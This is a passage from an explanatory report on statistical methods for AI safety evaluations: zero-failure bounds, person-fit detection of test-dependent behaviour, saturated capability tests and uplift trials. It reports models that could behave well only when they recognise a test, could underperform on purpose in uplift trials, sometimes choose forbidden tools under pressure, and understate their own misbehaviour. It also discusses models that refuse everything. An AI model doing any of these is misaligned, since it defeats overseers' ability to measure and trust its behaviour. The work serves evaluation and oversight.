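For such traits, a perfect score can give an upper bound as well as a lower one if the items limit the trait from both sides. For an ability, it gives only a lower bound. Suppose the hardest harmful request in a test needs a strictness of at least 1, and the trickiest harmless request needs a strictness of at most 3. A system that reliably passes everything must then have a strictness roughly between 1 and 3. A test with only harmful requests sets no upper limit, so it treats refusal as an ability, where more is always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that in this case their model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

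Sometimes no single level of strictness works for every request. If a system needs a strictness of at least 2.5 to refuse one harmful request and at most 2 to answer one harmless request, it can't reliably do both by adjusting its strictness. It has to get better at telling the two requests apart, an ability that does no harm in excess.

Applying the model to refusal is an extrapolation, because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested it on other traits: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to give opinions without enough knowledge. They used prompts to push 12 language models towards seven levels of each trait. The correlation between the intended and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of language model and trait, including only 4 of the 12 for introversion. The method can therefore detect a known change in most of these traits.

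Adding the traits to a model of capabilities also slightly improved predictions of success on benchmarks left out of the fitting. The chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure rose by an average of 0.019. On new items from benchmarks included in the fitting, the gain was 0.0015 and not significant.

A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), released 8,376 items for 28 traits. Each item tests for either too much or too little of a trait, so researchers need both kinds to find a trait's position. The positions of the items are also uncertain. When a language model judged the suitable range for each item without seeing the intended one, it matched both ends exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The scale has only seven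 levels, so an error of one level matters.

### What zero failures can show

On tests of harmful behaviour, the best possible result is often zero failures. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) ran nine behavioural evaluations on 12 model configurations to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. In nine pairings of configuration and evaluation, the model never misbehaved, so there was no variation to predict. Eight of these pairings involved frontier models.

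For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each tested with and without reasoning, never took the harmful action in scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die. The researchers ran each of the 24 conditions 20 times. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning never broke the rules on seven airline customer-service tasks, each run eight times. The table applies the earlier calculation for perfect scores to these results.

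| Test | Failures | Upper bound if all runs are independent | Upper bound if runs of the same condition always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions, 24 conditions | 0 of 480 | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Airline rules, 7 tasks | 0 of 56 | 5.2% | 34.8% |

The right bound is probably between those in the last two columns, because repeated runs of one scenario tend to have similar results. Even the larger bounds hold only for situations like those in the test.

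A system may get a top score only because the temptations in the test were weak. Suppose it resists weak temptations, of difficulty 0, 99.9 per cent of the time. It has a 62 per cent chance of no failures in 480 independent runs. Under the Rasch model, its ability is 6.9, so it would give in to temptations of difficulty 4 about 5 per cent of the time, and to those of difficulty 7 about half the time.

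Attackers can also try again. If 0.22 per cent of harmful requests succeed and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 20 per cent chance of at least one success. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and attackers learn from their failures. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that safety tests state in advance how many attempts an attacker gets.

A test can miss rare misbehaviour even if its items are realistic. If a system misbehaves once in 10,000 runs on average, a test of 480 runs has about a 95 per cent chance of showing no failures. It takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. In a million similar situations in actual use, the system would fail about 100 times.

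Finally, the system may have scored well because it recognized the test. Blandfort and Pawar say their controls can't detect this, so the frontier models' near-zero rates "could reflect detection rather than disposition". They don't show that any of the models recognized a test.

Scale Labs' *PropensityBench*, which gives models access to forbidden high-risk tools, reported that frontier models frequently chose them under pressure. On the ten scenarios from this benchmark that Blandfort and Pawar used for their final results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning never chose the forbidden tools. The newer models may be safer, but the ten scenarios may also be easier than the rest of the benchmark, or the developers may have trained against it because it is public. Running older and newer models on new scenarios with stronger pressure would help separate these explanations.

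If a safety test found no failures, a model's statement that it would never misbehave adds little. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would misbehave in a given situation, the answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the models' measured behaviour. The models also gave rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

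### Looking for test-dependent behaviour

The pattern of a system's responses can sometimes show that it behaves differently in tests. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising the pattern is, given the system's estimated ability. Suppose a test has ten requests that a typical system of a certain strictness refuses 90 per cent of the time, and ten that it refuses 30 per cent of the time. Two systems each refuse 12 of the 20.

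| System | Refused of the ten easy to refuse | Refused of the ten hard to refuse | Person-fit statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pattern | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Unusual pattern | 5 | 7 | −5.0 |

The statistic is the log-likelihood of the responses minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. The second system refused many requests that are hard to refuse but complied with many that are easy to refuse. It may be following a rule that the test's designers didn't expect.

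Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench by instructing models to be especially cautious because they were being evaluated. In some runs, the instruction applied only to one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The statistic flagged 80 to 100 per cent of these runs, depending on the wording of the instruction. When the instruction applied to every request, it flagged 18 to 70 per cent. Each rate comes from just 10 or 11 runs. The threshold also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models.

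Uniform caution is harder to detect because it looks like the ordinary behaviour of a stricter model. Auditors who have an earlier estimate of the model's ability can check whether a new estimate differs. Combining this check with person-fit caught 94 to 97 per cent of the cases, but the earlier estimate must have been made when the model wasn't being unusually cautious.

These rates apply only to models that followed a prompt. The researchers warn that a model that varies its behaviour more strategically might be harder to catch. If such behaviour is rare, false alarms could also outnumber correct detections. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models behave selectively. A method that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would flag 18 of the 20, along with 98 ordinary models.

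Person-fit statistics cannot help interpret a perfect score, because they rely on unexpected failures and a system that passes every item has none. A model that refuses everything in the test but almost nothing in actual use would have the same test results as a very strict model. To tell them apart, auditors would have to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in actual use, or in tests that are harder to recognize as tests.

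### When a capability test can no longer rule out danger

Developers use some tests of dangerous capability to rule out a risk. If every system able to give serious help with an attack would pass a test, a system that fails it isn't dangerous in that way, but many harmless systems may pass too. Suppose one system in ten has the dangerous capability, and all of these pass. If 10 per cent of the harmless systems also pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10 to 53 per cent. If 90 per cent of them pass, it raises the probability only to 11 per cent. A pass on such a saturated test is almost no evidence of danger, and because few systems fail, developers can seldom use the test to rule out the risk.

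Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in the newsletter lifearchitect's *Special edition* (2026), reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, which therefore "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". ASL-4 is one of the levels Anthropic uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR's time-horizon tasks also had too few items that were hard enough.

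The replacement evidence included estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity, which ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. Estimates this far apart are weak grounds for a precise conclusion, though they do concern real work rather than artificial tasks. The system card also mentions new, harder tests of the model's safeguards.

The risk assessments for two later models relied partly on comparison with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model didn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It also says Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

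This argument is reasonable if the comparison is sound, since a weaker system with similar dispositions should not be more dangerous. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in one dangerous area. The comparison also has to use tests with headroom. And if the developer underestimated the risk of the earlier model, the later assessment will repeat the error.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the critic thezvi agreed with releasing that model under the lower level, ASL-3, but argued that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Because the case for Opus 5 relied partly on Fable 5, this criticism now applies to Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5.

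### Measuring what people can do with a model

In biology, testers have turned to uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists their results beside those of older tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 was close to saturating the long-form biological-risk tests, and in an uplift trial, people using it scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. Anthropic could no longer rule out the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and treated the model as having crossed it. A later 2025 model saturated the long-form tests and had an uplift of 1.97. The paper describes the case for ruling out the higher threshold for that model as "less clear".

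The paper argues that models have a large, saturated effect on access to information, a substantial but not yet saturated effect on design work, and a small, uncertain effect on completing the entire process. A top score on a knowledge test is therefore poor evidence about whether a beginner could carry out an attack.

Uplift ratios can also have a ceiling. If people without the model average 50 out of 100, those with it can't average more than twice that, however much it helps them. If the unaided group averages 60, the highest possible ratio is 1.67. Two models that differ in how much they help could therefore have the same ratio because the task was too easy. Trials should report both groups' scores and how many people reached the maximum, as well as the ratio.

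*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes what developers' safety frameworks generally require of such trials. The participants must be non-experts, the model's help must be enough for them to reliably produce and use a weapon, and the improvement must be statistically significant and large enough to matter. The paper proposes that participants write plans, which experts then grade. This tests whether a model would help someone produce and use a weapon much more directly than a multiple-choice test does. But a good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out, and a trial with few participants could miss an important improvement.

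A system that recognizes a test of disposition may behave better than usual, but one that recognizes an uplift trial may help less than it could, which would lower its score and make it look less dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests this as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers have good reason to think the system did its best.

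### Keeping saturated tests as regression checks

A test that can't measure further improvement may still detect a serious decline. Suppose a system with a strictness of 6 is tested on 100 harmful requests of difficulty 0. The developer reruns the test after every update and investigates if the system complies with three or more requests.

| Strictness after the update | Expected failures | Chance of an alarm |
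|---|---|---|
| 6 (no change) | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 3% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 27% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 86% |

The saturated test rarely gives a false alarm and usually catches a fall of three logits. It would almost always miss a fall of one logit, even though this makes failures 2.7 times as common. Passing the test is therefore evidence against a large fall, but developers need harder requests to detect a small one.

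Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend short safety tests for monitoring models during development, since fine-tuning, compression or a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the scores on several of their benchmarks. This reduced the amount of testing by 97 to 99 per cent, which can make frequent checks practical. These benchmarks still separated many of the models, so the result doesn't show how well a short test would work on a saturated benchmark.

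Safety items that every model passes may be especially useful for checking a new version of a model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* removed many safety items because all the generative models agreed on them, which makes sense when comparing models. But if a new version fails a request that over a hundred other models handled correctly, its developer should want to know why.

Developers should also compare results item by item. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, 41 pairs of models were so close in ability that a 40-item test couldn't separate them on any benchmark, yet the two models in a pair typically got different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 items. An update could change a model's behaviour just as much without changing its scores. But some changes are only noise. When the researchers queried the same model twice, its results typically changed on 2.8 per cent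 of the items in Do-Not-Answer and 25 per cent of those in TruthfulQA, so developers need to measure this variation before deciding how many changed results should trigger an alert.

A regression check on refusals should include harmless requests, or an update that makes the model refuse everything will pass. It also needs newly worded requests from time to time, because a model that has seen the old ones in training may keep refusing them after it has started to comply with similar ones.
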